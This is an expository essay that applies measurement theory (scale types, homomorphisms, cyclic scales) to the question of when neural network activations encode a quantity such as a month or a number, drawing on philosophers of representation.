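# Using measurement theory to test whether neural network activations encode a quantity

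## What it takes for numbers to represent a quantity

Measurement theory is the study of how numbers represent attributes of things, such as length, temperature or loudness. Its main question is which facts about the numbers reflect facts about the things, and which reflect only a convention, like the choice of metres over feet. Physicists and mathematicians began the subject in the late nineteenth century. Psychologists and other social scientists did much of the later work, because they wanted to know whether sensations and preferences could be measured.

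A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network computes with long lists of numbers, and researchers often report that a pattern in those lists encodes a month, a quantity or a date. But numbers measure something only if the way they are assigned meets certain conditions. Measurement theory supplies these conditions, and they are easiest to see in the measurement of length.

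### Rods laid end to end

The introduction to *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and colleagues, 1971) starts with a set of straight, rigid rods. When rods a and b lie side by side, flush at one end, a is longer than b, written a ≻ b, if it sticks out past b at the other end. If neither sticks out, the two are equivalent in length, written a ~ b. The rods can also be concatenated, which means they are laid end to end in a straight line and treated as a new rod, a ∘ b. A person can compare and concatenate rods, and observe the results, before assigning any numbers to them.

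Suppose we assign numbers to rods using only comparisons of their lengths. The first rod can get any number. A longer rod gets a larger number, a shorter rod gets a smaller one, and a rod whose length falls between two others gets a number between theirs. If φ(a) is the number assigned to rod a, the only condition is that a ≻ b if and only if φ(a) > φ(b). Three rods of increasing length could equally get 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900.

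Concatenation removes most of this freedom. Laying exact copies of a short rod a end to end gives lengths of a, 2a, 3a and so on, which form a standard sequence. A metre stick marked in millimetres holds the first thousand members of one. If rod b ends between the 480th and 481st marks, its length is between 0.480 and 0.481 when the unit is the metre stick, and between 48.0 and 48.1 when the unit is a centimetre rod. Finer sequences narrow the gap. The choice of unit is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the lengths of two rods, which comes from counting how many copies of a match each.

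Such a scale does not always exist. If the comparison is too coarse, rod b may look equal to c, and c equal to d, while b visibly sticks out past d. The scale would then need φ(b) = φ(c), φ(c) = φ(d) and φ(b) > φ(d), which is impossible. Whether a scale exists therefore depends on the rods and the method of comparing them.

### Structures, mappings and two kinds of theorem

The rods, the relation ≻ and the operation ∘ together make up a *relational structure*: a set of objects together with named relations or operations on them. Krantz and colleagues write it ⟨A, ≻, ∘⟩. The real numbers with "greater than" and addition form another relational structure, ⟨Re, >, +⟩. A *homomorphism* is a mapping from one relational structure to another that preserves the named relations and operations. For length this comes to two conditions:

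- a ≻ b if and only if φ(a) > φ(b)
- φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

The "if and only if" means that a longer rod must get a larger number, and a larger number must also mean a longer rod. Two rods may share a number, but only if they are equally long. On the representational view, to measure is to construct such a mapping, though realists such as Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, hold instead that to measure is to estimate the ratio of a magnitude to a unit.

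A *representation theorem* is a proof that any structure satisfying certain axioms has a homomorphism into a given numerical structure. Hermann von Helmholtz gave the physical assumptions behind additive measurement in 1887, and the mathematician Otto Hölder published an improved version in 1901. In the modern form that Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give to it, the axioms for an *extensive* structure ⟨X, ≿, ∘⟩ are close to the following, where x ≿ y means that x is at least as long as y:

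1. Weak order. For any x and y, either x ≿ y or y ≿ x; and if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.
2. Monotonicity. If x ≿ y and w ≿ z, then x ∘ w ≿ y ∘ z.
3. Solvability. If x ≻ y, some z is small enough that y ∘ z still does not exceed x.
4. Positivity. x ∘ y is longer than x and longer than y.
5. Associativity. (x ∘ y) ∘ z ~ x ∘ (y ∘ z).
6. The Archimedean axiom. For any x and y, some member of the standard sequence built from x is longer than y, so no object is infinitely larger than another.

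By Hölder's result, every structure of this kind has a mapping φ into the positive real numbers such that x ≿ y if and only if φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and φ(x ∘ y) = φ(x) + φ(y). All the axioms except solvability are necessary, meaning that they hold whenever an additive φ exists. Several of them can therefore be tested without assigning any numbers. For example, one can join rods in two different groupings and check that the results are equally long, or add the same rod to a longer and a shorter one and check that the first combination is still longer.

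A *uniqueness theorem* establishes how far two homomorphisms for the same structure can differ. For extensive structures, any two of them, φ and φ′, satisfy φ′ = αφ for some positive number α. *Representational Measurement Theory* (Luce and Suppes, 2002) gives a short argument for a finite case. If n objects all balance one another on a pan balance, then by additivity their total weight is n·φ(a) on one scale and n·φ′(a) on the other, where a is any one of the objects. The ratio of these totals is φ(a)/φ′(a) for every n, so the scales differ by one constant factor, the change of unit.

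The factor depends on having enough objects to compare. Krantz and colleagues describe five rods for which the only observations are

a₁∘a₅ ≻ a₃∘a₄ ≻ a₁∘a₂ ≻ a₅ ≻ a₄ ≻ a₃ ≻ a₂ ≻ a₁.

The lengths 10, 11, 12, 13 and 16 fit these observations, and so do 10, 10.5, 11, 12 and 14. The longest rod is 1.6 times the shortest in the first solution and 1.4 times in the second, so no change of unit converts one into the other. A small set of objects with few observed relations can leave much about the numbers undetermined, even for an attribute as well behaved as length.

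Using addition to represent the joining of rods is also a convention. Someone could record the square of each length, or its exponential, and lose no information. The squares would satisfy φ²(a ∘ b) = φ²(a) + 2φ(a)φ(b) + φ²(b), and the exponentials would satisfy e^φ(a ∘ b) = e^φ(a) · e^φ(b), so that joining rods would correspond to multiplying their numbers. Krantz and colleagues point out that these are also valid homomorphisms, but into a different numerical structure. The only reason to prefer addition is convenience. Either choice preserves the order of the rods and which joined rods match which. The claim that "the numbers add" is therefore incomplete unless it names both the operation on the objects and the corresponding operation on the numbers.

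### Scale types

In 1940 a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science reported on whether psychologists could measure sensation. A majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because nobody had found a way to combine sensations that works like laying rods end to end, which adds their lengths. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale was partly at issue, replied in 1946 that addition was the wrong thing to look for. He argued that a measurement is characterised by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

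A *permissible transformation* changes the assigned values while preserving every named relation. Measurements are classified into *scale types* by their permissible transformations. The types are nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio, which Stevens named, and absolute. Stevens also concluded from the classification that a statement about measured values is meaningful only if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. Narens and Luce caution that nobody has worked out exactly when this invariance is a sufficient test of meaning, but a statement that fails the test depends on an arbitrary choice.

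| Scale | Relations preserved | Permissible transformations | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | φ′ = f(φ), f any one-to-one function | "These two patients have the same blood group" | "The average blood group on this ward is 2.4" |
| Ordinal | order | φ′ = f(φ), f strictly increasing | "Topaz scratches quartz" | "Topaz is as far above quartz as quartz is above feldspar" |
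| Interval | order, and comparison of differences | φ′ = αφ + β, α > 0 | "Today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's" | "Today is twice as warm as yesterday", said of degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | order and addition | φ′ = αφ, α > 0 | "This rod is twice as long as that one" | "The length of this rod is greater than ten", with no unit given |
| Absolute | how many | φ′ = φ | "There are more than ten plums in the bowl" | "Twelve plums are more food than ten apples", on the strength of the count |

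For ordinal scales on a finite set, Krantz and colleagues prove the representation theorem by assigning each object the number of distinct levels at or below its own. Objects at the lowest level get 1, those at the next get 2, and so on. These numbers are evenly spaced only because they come from counting, so the spacing carries no information about the objects. Similarly, the minerals feldspar, quartz and topaz in the table are 6, 7 and 8 on the Mohs scale of hardness, but the equal steps only record their places in a ranking.

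Temperature shows why differences survive on an interval scale when ratios do not. A day that warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, and then to 40 °C, warms from 50 °F to 68 °F and then to 104 °F. The ratio of the first two readings is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first in both. In general the β cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, and the α cancels when one difference is divided by another:

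[(αφ(a) + β) − (αφ(b) + β)] / [(αφ(c) + β) − (αφ(d) + β)] = [φ(a) − φ(b)] / [φ(c) − φ(d)].

Stevens later added the log-interval scale, whose permissible transformations are φ′ = αφ^β for positive α and β. It is called log-interval because the logarithms of its values form an interval scale. Krantz and colleagues give density as an example and argue that many physical scales usually treated as ratio scales are of this type.

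An absolute scale allows no transformation that changes the numbers, so invariance doesn't rule out any statement about the values themselves. The statement about plums and apples fails instead because counting doesn't compare amounts of food. Luce and Suppes give the population of California as an example of a count. They also show how one extra relation can turn a ratio scale into an absolute one. If we know only which events are more probable and how separate events combine, probability is unique only up to a factor, and an event could have "probability" 50.1. Now add the relation "A is independent of B", which the numbers must represent as P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B). The event X that covers all possible outcomes is independent of itself, so P(X) = P(X)·P(X), and P(X) must be 0 or 1. It can't be 0 because X is more probable than an impossible event, so it must be 1, which fixes the factor.

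The scale type depends on the structure, meaning the objects plus the relations one has named, and it can change when someone names another relation. It doesn't depend on how the numbers look or on the instructions people followed to produce them. Krantz and colleagues judged that Stevens got this wrong. He asked listeners to assign numbers to sounds in proportion to how loud they seemed and called the result a ratio scale, without giving the relations or axioms that would make it one.

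Luce and Narens (1984), in *Classification of real measurement representations by scale type*, put the same idea in terms of symmetry. An automorphism of a structure is a one-to-one mapping of its objects onto themselves that keeps all the relations. For an idealised, unlimited supply of rods, sending every rod to one twice as long is an automorphism. An automorphism can send a given rod to a rod of any other length, and that single choice determines where all the others go, which is characteristic of a ratio scale. An interval scale requires two choices. Luce and Narens report that, for ordered structures that fill the whole line, only ratio scales, interval scales and one type in between have this much symmetry without being too loose to be useful. A finite set of objects in a strict order has only one automorphism, which leaves every object where it is. Luce and Narens had no useful classification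 for such cases and doubted that one would be found.

### When the basic relation is a difference

Temperatures do not join as rods do. Pouring water at 10 °C into water at 20 °C does not make water at 30 °C. What one can compare is the step from one temperature to another, and a *difference structure* takes this comparison as basic. Its named relation holds among four objects: a minus b equals c minus d, or in the ordered version, a minus b is at least as great as c minus d. The word "minus" stands for an observation here, for example that a column of mercury moves equally far in both cases. Writing ab for the step between a and b, a homomorphism has to satisfy

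ab ≿ cd if and only if φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d).

Two testable conditions follow. First, reversing the steps must reverse the comparison, so if ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba. Second, joining consecutive steps must preserve the comparison, so if ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′. The second condition is easy to violate. For example, a judge might treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 11 to 12, and the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 12 to 13, but the step from 1 to 3 as larger than the step from 11 to 13. No assignment of values to these numbers can reproduce those judgements as differences, even if the judge orders the numbers perfectly.

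Where the joining condition holds, the step ab followed by the step bc amounts to the step ac, so adjacent steps behave like rods laid end to end. Narens and Luce trace difference measurement back to Hölder's 1901 paper and note that, for this reason, few people saw it as a real departure from extensive measurement. Given the ordered relation and a sufficiently rich set of objects, φ is unique up to φ′ = αφ + β. The steps have a natural zero, the step from an object to itself, and lie on a ratio scale, while the objects themselves lie only on an interval scale.

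Conjoint measurement can find equal steps in a quantity without a ruler. Krantz and colleagues use the example of discomfort caused by heat and humidity together. Suppose that 30 °C at 40% humidity is exactly as uncomfortable as 25 °C at 70%. If the effects of temperature and humidity simply add up, going from 25 to 30 °C adds as much discomfort as going from 40% to 70% humidity. If 25 °C at 40% is also as uncomfortable as 21 °C at 70%, going from 21 to 25 °C adds that same amount. The humidity step can therefore be used to mark off equal steps of discomfort along the temperature axis, even though they are unequal in degrees. The method needs only judgements of the form "this combination is worse than that one". It gave an answer to the 1940 commission because it yields an interval scale without concatenating sensations.

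### Going round in a circle

Stevens's four scale types don't cover compass directions, hours on a clock face or months of the year, because these values return to where they started, unlike values along a line of real numbers. Measuring such attributes requires distinguishing three levels, according to how much structure the objects have.

The weakest is *cyclic order*, the relation "going round from a, one meets b before c". It takes three objects, because on a circle "b comes after a" is true of every pair. If the relation holds for (a, b, c), it also holds for (b, c, a) and fails for (c, b, a). If it holds for (a, b, c) and (a, c, d), it also holds for (a, b, d). Numbers represent it as positions round a circle, and the permissible transformations include any stretching or squeezing of the circle that keeps the points in the same order and direction. "Going round from March, one meets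 June before October" is therefore meaningful, but "June is as far from March as September is from June" is not, because cyclic order alone doesn't determine distances. Counting the steps between the twelve months and treating them as equal would add distances that the order doesn't contain, just as it would in a ranking.

A *cyclic interval scale* adds the difference relation. Differences round the circle are meaningful but the starting point is arbitrary. To write this down one needs equality up to whole turns, for which the usual notation is a triple bar: x ≡ y (mod P) means that x and y differ by a whole number of turns of size P. The homomorphism condition for equal steps is then

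a minus b equals c minus d if and only if φ(a) − φ(b) ≡ φ(c) − φ(d) (mod P),

and the permissible transformations are the rotations, φ′ ≡ φ + β (mod P). Unlike temperature, the scale has no free factor α once P has a value, because the full turn serves as a unit that nobody had to choose. Writing 360 in place of 12 for the full turn multiplies everything by 30, but it also changes the numerical structure.

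Rotations of a circle are the only transformations that preserve both equal differences and cyclic order, but other transformations preserve equal differences alone. If twelve equally spaced points on a circle are numbered from 0 to 11, multiplying each number by 5, modulo 12, preserves every equality between differences and keeps the points distinct. But it moves points 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 5 and 3, so going round from 0, the third point now comes before the second. Multiplying by 7 also scrambles the order, and multiplying by 11 reverses it.

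Months are the standard example. Adding six months to August gives February wherever the numbering starts. If January is 1, August is 8 and the sum is 14, which becomes 2, or February, after subtracting 12. If January is 0, August is 7 and the sum is 13, which becomes 1, again February. If March is 0, August is 5 and the sum is 11, which is also February.

"August plus March" behaves differently. With January as 1 the sum is 8 + 3 = 11, November. With January as 0 it is 7 + 2 = 9, October. With March as 0 it is 5 + 0 = 5, and August plus March is August. The algebra behind this is short. If every label goes up by β, the sum of two labels goes up by 2β, while the label of any particular month goes up by only β, so the sum now points to a different month. In "August plus six months" only one of the two terms is a month. The other is a displacement, which has the same size under every numbering.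 (The displacement here counts months, not days. In days the steps are uneven, since February is shorter than the rest.)

The scale type again depends on which relations the numbers must represent. We can also ask which of two months comes earlier in the year, but this adds a new relation, a cut between December and January, and we can then no longer rotate the numbers freely.

The displacements themselves belong to the strongest level, *cyclic addition with a fixed zero*. Six months followed by nine months has the same effect on the calendar as three months. Turns of a wheel work in the same way, and so do angles: LibreTexts' *Reals modulo 2π* expresses the rule as ∠AOB + ∠BOC ≡ ∠AOC, where angles that differ by a full turn of 2π count as the same. Here there is an operation ∘ on the objects, and the condition is

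φ(a ∘ b) ≡ φ(a) + φ(b) (mod P).

This condition determines which displacement has the value zero. Let o be the displacement that changes nothing. Since o ∘ o is o, φ(o) ≡ 2φ(o), and so φ(o) ≡ 0. Rotating all the values by β would break the equation. If the structure also includes the direction round the circle, choosing P determines every value. With twelve displacements, for instance, the smallest one repeated twelve times must return to zero, so its value is a multiple of P/12. Only P/12 itself puts all twelve in the right order. "This turn, made three times, is the same as that turn" is meaningful whatever the value of P, but "This turn has a value above 100" is meaningful only once somebody states whether the full turn is 360 or 2π.

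Hölder's theorem does not cover this case, because several of its axioms are false on a circle. If turns are ordered by their size in degrees, from 0 up to 360, a turn of 200 followed by another of 200 gives 40, which is less than 200, so positivity fails. Adding 200 to a turn of 100 gives 300, but adding it to a larger turn of 200 gives 40, so monotonicity fails too. The standard sequence built on a quarter turn runs 90, 180, 270, 0, 90 and never gets past 300, so the Archimedean axiom also fails. *Periodic extensive measurement* (Luce, 1971) deals with periodic attributes like this one. It draws on Hölder, on L. S. Rieger's papers on cyclically ordered groups, and on work about angles by H. Lenz and H. Zassenhaus ("What is an angle?").

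A circle can also be drawn in ordinary coordinates by placing each value x at the point (cos(2πx/P), sin(2πx/P)), which spaces the values evenly around the circle. Changing the starting point rotates the circle about its centre.

### The terms for networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of *layers*, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the previous layer. A language model, the kind of network that continues a text, first splits the text into words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then computes a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Each of these lists is an *activation*, a vector that may contain thousands of numbers. For the prompt "Six months after August is", the activation at the word "August" in an early layer and the activation at the last word in a late layer can hold quite different information.

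Activations for the same value, such as "Monday", vary with the rest of the sentence, so researchers often work with a *centroid*, the average activation over many prompts that share that value. The centroids for the twelve months can look tidier than the individual activations they summarise. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface a *manifold* when a set of activations or centroids seems to lie on it.

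A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read a variable from activations. For a quantity on a line, the probe computes one weighted sum of the activations. For a cyclic variable, it can compute two, to predict the cosine and sine of the variable's position on the circle. A *Fourier feature* is a pair of activation coordinates that vary as the cosine and sine of a number, with a fixed period.

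A successful probe shows that a researcher can recover the variable from the activation, but testing whether the network uses what the probe reads requires an intervention. *Patching* means replacing part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and observing the output. For example, one could copy part of the activation at "May" in "Six months after May is" into the activation at "August" in "Six months after August is", and check whether the answer changes from February to November. *Steering* means moving an activation in a chosen direction or along a chosen curve and observing the output. For example, one could move the activation for August a twelfth of the way round a supposed circle of months and check whether the network continues as if the prompt contained "September".

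## Applying the measurement test to activations

In ordinary measurement, numbers represent objects such as rods. In a network, activations represent things that are often themselves numbers, but can also be months or dates. When the variable is the month, the twelve months take the place of the rods, and relations such as "three months after" take the place of "longer than". Activations take the place of the numbers assigned to rods, and relations among activations take the place of "greater than" and addition. The *encoding*, written e, maps each value of the variable to an activation, so e(August) is the activation the network computes for August at one layer and one position in the text.

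The test is harder to apply to activations than to rods, partly because a rod has one length, while August gets a slightly different activation in every sentence. Letting e(August) be the centroid of these activations gives it a single value, but a relation can then hold among the twelve months' centroids and fail for many of the individual activations.

The other, more fundamental difficulty is that activations have no standard "greater than". Anyone who assigns numbers to rods already knows what "greater than" and "plus" mean for numbers, but activations are vectors with thousands of coordinates. One activation can be further than another along some direction, closer to a third, or further around a curve. These relations can order the same activations differently, so the researcher has to choose one.

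### A definition

Activations *encode variable V on scale S* if, for every relation that defines S, some named relation among activations holds exactly when the first relation holds among the corresponding values. For order, the condition is

a > b if and only if e(a) ≻ e(b),

where ≻ now stands for whatever relation the researcher has named. A common choice is "further along the direction w". It compares w·e(a) with w·e(b), where the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. With real data the match is never exact, so the researcher also has to state a tolerance.

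The "if and only if" matters here as it did for rods. Rizza (2025) calls a mapping that meets it a strong homomorphism, because some writers use "homomorphism" for mappings that need only satisfy the left-to-right half. That half alone is too weak a test, because a network that gave every number the same activation would pass it. Whenever a is at most b, e(a) would still be at most as far along w as e(b).

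The claim "this layer encodes the month" is therefore incomplete until someone names a scale and a relation among activations. Each scale asks for something different:

| Scale | Relation among the values | What the activations must show | What may change without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | Separability: different values have distinguishable activations | everything else about their arrangement |
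| Ordinal | order | One relation puts the activations in the order of the values | the spacing |
| Interval | order, and comparison of differences | Equal steps in value match equal steps between activations, over the whole range | the starting point and the size of a step |
| Ratio | order and addition | One operation turns e(a) and e(b) into e(a + b), and combining with e(0) changes nothing | the size of a step |
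| Absolute | how many, with a relation that fixes the unit, such as multiplication | A second operation turns e(a) and e(b) into e(a × b), and combining with e(1) changes nothing | nothing |
| Cyclic order | "going round from a, one meets b before c" | The activations follow one another round a closed loop in the right order | the spacing and the starting point |
| Cyclic interval | cyclic order, and equal differences round the circle | The same step leads from each value to the next, and a full turn of steps leads back to the start | the starting point |
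| Cyclic addition with a fixed zero | addition up to whole turns | One operation combines displacements, and the zero displacement changes nothing | nothing, once the full turn has a value |

Most decoding results establish separability. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the *sensitivity* of a neural response r to a feature s as I(s;r)/H(s). H(s) is the feature's entropy, or how uncertain we are about it beforehand, and I(s;r) is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. For twelve equally likely months, H(s) is log₂ 12, about 3.6 bits. If the activation always identifies the month, sensitivity is 1. It is still 1 if we shuffle the activations among the months, so that April gets November's old activation and so on. This is because the measure depends only on how reliably the activations identify the months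 and ignores how either are arranged. A perfect score therefore supports only a nominal scale, and the same is true of a probe that picks one of twelve labels.

Interval scales differ from ratio scales in allowing an arbitrary offset. Suppose that e(n) = c + n·d, where c and d are fixed vectors, so that the activations for 0, 1, 2 and so on lie evenly along a line. Subtraction removes c, so e(5) − e(3) equals e(9) − e(7), as an interval scale requires. But e(2) + e(3) is 2c + 5d, while e(5) is c + 5d. The extra c is the same surplus as in the "August plus March" example. Vector addition therefore represents the addition of numbers only if c is zero. Alternatively, the network could subtract c after each addition. The operation that represents addition would then be "add, and subtract c", and combining any activation with e(0), which equals c, would leave it unchanged.

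On a circle, equal steps are equal rotations, not equal vector differences. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, a rotation of 30 degrees takes each month to the next, and twelve such rotations return to the start. Adding the same vector twelve times returns to the start only if the vector is zero. The vector from January to February is the exact opposite of the vector from July to August, although both steps are one month long.

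### Three vectors

A toy network makes the difference between order and spacing concrete. Its activations have two coordinates, and it gives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 these vectors:

e(1) = (1, 2)
e(2) = (2, 4)
e(3) = (4, 8)

Let ≻ be "has a larger first coordinate". The first coordinates, 1, 2 and 4, are in the right order, so the encoding passes the ordinal test.

An interval scale must also preserve the equality 2 − 1 = 3 − 2. If vector subtraction represents the subtraction of numbers, e(2) − e(1) should equal e(3) − e(2). The first difference is (1, 2) and the second is (2, 4), so the encoding fails. Choosing another direction w doesn't help, because the three vectors lie on one straight line and the second step is twice the first along every direction in which the steps are nonzero. If the vectors were not on a line, some w would make the two steps equal, so a good fit could result from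 the choice of w alone. Three values supply only one equation of this kind, which is enough to refute an interval claim but far too little to establish one.

But this result depends on the choice of vector subtraction. Each activation is double the one before it, so if equal ratios between activations represent equal differences between numbers, the same three vectors pass as an interval scale. The exponentials of length behaved in the same way, with multiplication representing the joining of rods.

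The three vectors alone give no reason to prefer subtraction over ratios, but the rest of the network might. Suppose a later layer has to turn the activation for each number into the activation for the next. If it adds (1, 2), it correctly turns e(1) into e(2), but it turns e(2) into (3, 6), which is not the activation for any of the three numbers. If it doubles its input, it gets both answers right. Philosophers of representation disagree about whether a researcher may appeal to what the later layer does or must look only at the activations.

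### The case for resemblance

A map represents a town because the marks on it are arranged as the streets are. The philosopher Chris Swoyer generalized this idea in 1991 as *structural representation*, in which the relations among the parts of a representation match the relations among the parts of what it represents. One can then reason about the representation and apply the conclusions to the thing represented, which Swoyer called surrogative reasoning. Measuring length allows this, since one can add the lengths of two planks to find out whether together they will span a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* says that any acceptable theory of scientific representation must account for surrogative reasoning.

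Mirroring is easy to achieve if any relation is allowed. Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, imagines a thermometer in which 0 °C corresponds to a column 12 cm high, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. If we define a relation among heights that puts 12 cm before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm, the mapping is technically a homomorphism, because the invented order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. Maley therefore allows only *natural* relations, meaning the greater-than and less-than relations that magnitudes already have. An ordinary thermometer qualifies because a higher temperature goes with a taller column, and "taller" needs no invented definition.

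This rule excludes the scrambled thermometer without appealing to a user's intentions. It also covers cases where one object represents several things. In a photograph, for example, position on the paper preserves position in the scene, and shades of grey separately preserve amounts of light. Similarly, one could test separately whether some coordinates of an activation preserve the order of months and others the order of years.

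Maley's account also allows for limited resolution. A column that moves in 1 cm steps from 0 to 100 cm has 101 possible heights for a continuous range of temperatures, so many temperatures must share a height. A network might similarly give 1,001 and 1,002 the same activation and still correctly order numbers that are further apart. In that case the "if and only if" condition applies to bands of values.

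However, naturalness helps less with activations than with mercury, because a column of liquid has one obvious magnitude, its height, while a vector with thousands of coordinates has a magnitude along every direction, as well as lengths, distances and angles, all of which can be ordered from less to greater. In the toy network, differences and ratios are both natural. Maley also intends the account only to classify something already accepted as a representation, not to explain what makes it one.

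### The demand for matching operations

The psychologist Randy Gallistel starts from that open question in *Learning and Representation* (2017). He defines a representation as a *functioning homomorphism*, in which processes in the representing system run parallel to processes in the represented one, and the system uses the parallel to deal with the world. His example is dead reckoning, which animals use to keep track of where their nest is. As an animal moves, its displacements add up to its position. Its brain adds each new displacement to a stored sum of the earlier ones and uses the total to set a course for home. The stored sum must not shrink with time, because the brain of an animal sitting still would then register it as getting closer to the nest. Whether the sum represents the animal's position therefore depends on how the brain uses it and whether the resulting courses lead home.

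The same standard applies to numbers. Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes, in *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers*, argue that calling a brain's internal magnitudes numbers is justified only if the brain can do arithmetic on them. Much of their evidence comes from animals. Meck and Church trained rats to press one lever after a two-second noise and another after a four-second noise. When they then played long series of noise bursts, the rats pressed the "two-second" lever after about 10 bursts and the "four-second" lever after about 20, as if each burst were worth 0.2 seconds.

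That result shows that rats compare counts and durations on a common scale, but not how the scale is spaced. If the brain stored the logarithm of both, 10 bursts would still match two seconds. Boysen and Berntson tested addition, which takes more than knowing which of two amounts is larger. Their chimpanzees walked round a room, saw oranges, or numerals standing for oranges, in two places, and then picked the numeral for the total.

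The two standards can give very different results for digital codes. In binary, fifteen is 01111 and sixteen is 10000, so these neighbouring numbers differ in all five digits, while fifteen and seven (00111) differ in only one. Gallistel and colleagues use this contrast to argue that animals, which confuse neighbouring numbers, store magnitudes rather than discrete symbols. Maley says that a digital thermometer's pattern for 15 is simply different from its pattern for 14, neither greater nor less. Judged by resemblance, binary code is therefore little better than nominal. But a computer's adding circuit takes the patterns for fifteen and one and produces the pattern for sixteen. Together, the patterns and the circuit preserve addition exactly, which is all a ratio scale requires.

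That favours Gallistel's demand, because it would be odd to deny that a pocket calculator encodes numbers. But too many systems meet the demand if it is the only test. A table listing every sum also maps fifteen and one to sixteen, and it would still work if one scrambled the patterns that stand for numbers and changed the table to match. Any network that answers addition questions correctly would then encode numbers on a ratio scale somehow, and one could infer nothing from this about how its activations are arranged. To learn about the arrangement, one has to first name a fairly simple relation among activations, as Maley's rule encourages, and then test whether the network's computation depends on it.

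Mallory takes roughly this position in *Formats of representation in large language models*. Mallory calls a set of representations *analogue* if its structure mirrors some structure in the world, and *structural* only if some operation in the system uses the relations among its members. Language models have such an operation, called attention. It takes dot products of vectors computed from the activations at different positions, and the results determine how much information each position passes on. The relation between two activations therefore affects what the model computes next. An older design, the recurrent network, compresses the text so far into one running vector and has no operation that compares the vectors for two words. Mallory therefore holds that the relations between vectors in a recurrent network represent nothing, even if they look orderly.

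Analogue structure can be useful even when nothing exploits it, because a small disturbance to an activation then causes only a small error in what it represents. But Mallory points out that a medium can gain dimensions without gaining operations that are sensitive to them. So an activation may arrange the months in a ring in two of its coordinates without any later layer using that ring. Pohl and colleagues address the same problem in brains by asking whether a response is *functional*, meaning that later processes use it. Activity can spill over into an area that plays no part in the task, and a decoder would find the feature there too. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, go further and define the format of a representation by the computational transformations it can undergo.

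### Two kinds of sceptic

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin accepts the idea of structural representation but denies that anyone has found one in a brain. He uses a four-part test from Paweł Gładziejewski. The representation must be structurally similar to its target. The similarity must guide what the system does, so that a better match makes success more likely. The similarity must be able to guide the system even when it is out of contact with the target, as when someone at home uses a map to plan a walk. The system must also be able to detect its own errors. Facchin examines reports on single neurons, on maps formed by groups of neurons and on *activation spaces*, and concludes that none of them meets the conditions. Activation spaces are the closest of the three to the vectors in an artificial network.

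His reading of "structurally similar" is usefully strict. Each part of the representation must correspond to one part of the target, and the same relation between parts must represent the target relation throughout. Facchin's counterexample is a map that shows some distances between cities by distance on the paper and others by how dark the dots are. An encoding of the year would fail in the same way if one direction ordered January to June and an unrelated one ordered July to December. The one-to-one rule is harder to defend in full. It excludes a dot that stands for both Paris and Rome, which would mislead the map's user, and two months with the same activation, which would fail even a nominal test. But it also excludes a network with many activations for August, which is only redundant. Mallory, who once required one-to-one mappings, now sees no reason to exclude redundancy.

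Facchin's conclusion concerns what neuroscientists have observed in brains, and it doesn't carry over directly to artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation in a language model and replace any of them, so they can directly test the second condition, that a better match improves performance.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, doubts that we need to settle whether a mechanism "really" represents something. Richmond thinks that talk of representation lets scientists project the structure of a familiar domain onto an unfamiliar mechanism, whereas philosophers usually assume that it picks out a special property, which they then try to define. An engineer who says that a wire carries a 1 is using logic to model the circuit's causes and effects. Historians of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device, describe one pin-and-slot part as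 representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion, and from this they can tell how the part should move. Whether the part "really" represents the Moon makes no difference to the explanation. Richmond calls this a realist view because such descriptions can get the mechanism's causal structure right or wrong.

On Richmond's view, the claim that layer 5 encodes months on a circle means only that a circle is a good model of what layer 5 does. That model still predicts how steering an activation around the circle should change what the network does next. Gallistel would ask for the same steering experiment. They would disagree about whether a success shows that the network has a representation or only that the circle is a good model of it, but the scale type is the same whichever of them is right.

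### Measurement theory applied to minds and computers

A few philosophers have brought measurement theory into this debate. Matthews (1994), in *The measure of mind*, uses it to understand belief. In "Ana weighs 60 kilograms", the number picks out Ana's weight by its place among other numbers, and isn't something inside her. Matthews explores the idea that "Ana believes that the shop is shut" works in a similar way, with a proposition in place of the number. If so, the sentence can be true even if nothing inside Ana has the proposition's structure. Likewise, describing a network's activation as "37" doesn't show that the activation has parts corresponding to the 3 and the 7, or to anything else in the notation.

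Eli Dresner linked measurement to computation in *Measurement-Theoretic Representation and Computation-Theoretic Realization* (2010). *Measurement and Computational Skepticism* (2017), by Matthews and Dresner, uses that link to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle argue that there is no fact about which function a physical system computes, because virtually any object computes every function under some mapping. Matthews and Dresner reply that parallel reasoning would show that there is no fact about what anything weighs or how long it is, which is absurd, so the original argument must be flawed. Anyone who relies on this reply must explain why the ordinary mapping for length is better than a contrived one. For rods, the explanation is that people fix the comparison and the joining operation before assigning any numbers. For a network, the nearest equivalent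 is to fix the relation among activations before looking at the fit, and to choose a relation that the network can be shown to use.

This suggests a stricter definition. Activations encode V on scale S *for the network* if relations among the activations preserve the relations that define S, and the network's later computation depends on those relations among activations. The toy network then encodes 1, 2 and 3 on an interval scale if its later layer doubles the encoded number, but only on an ordinal scale if that layer just checks which first coordinate is larger.

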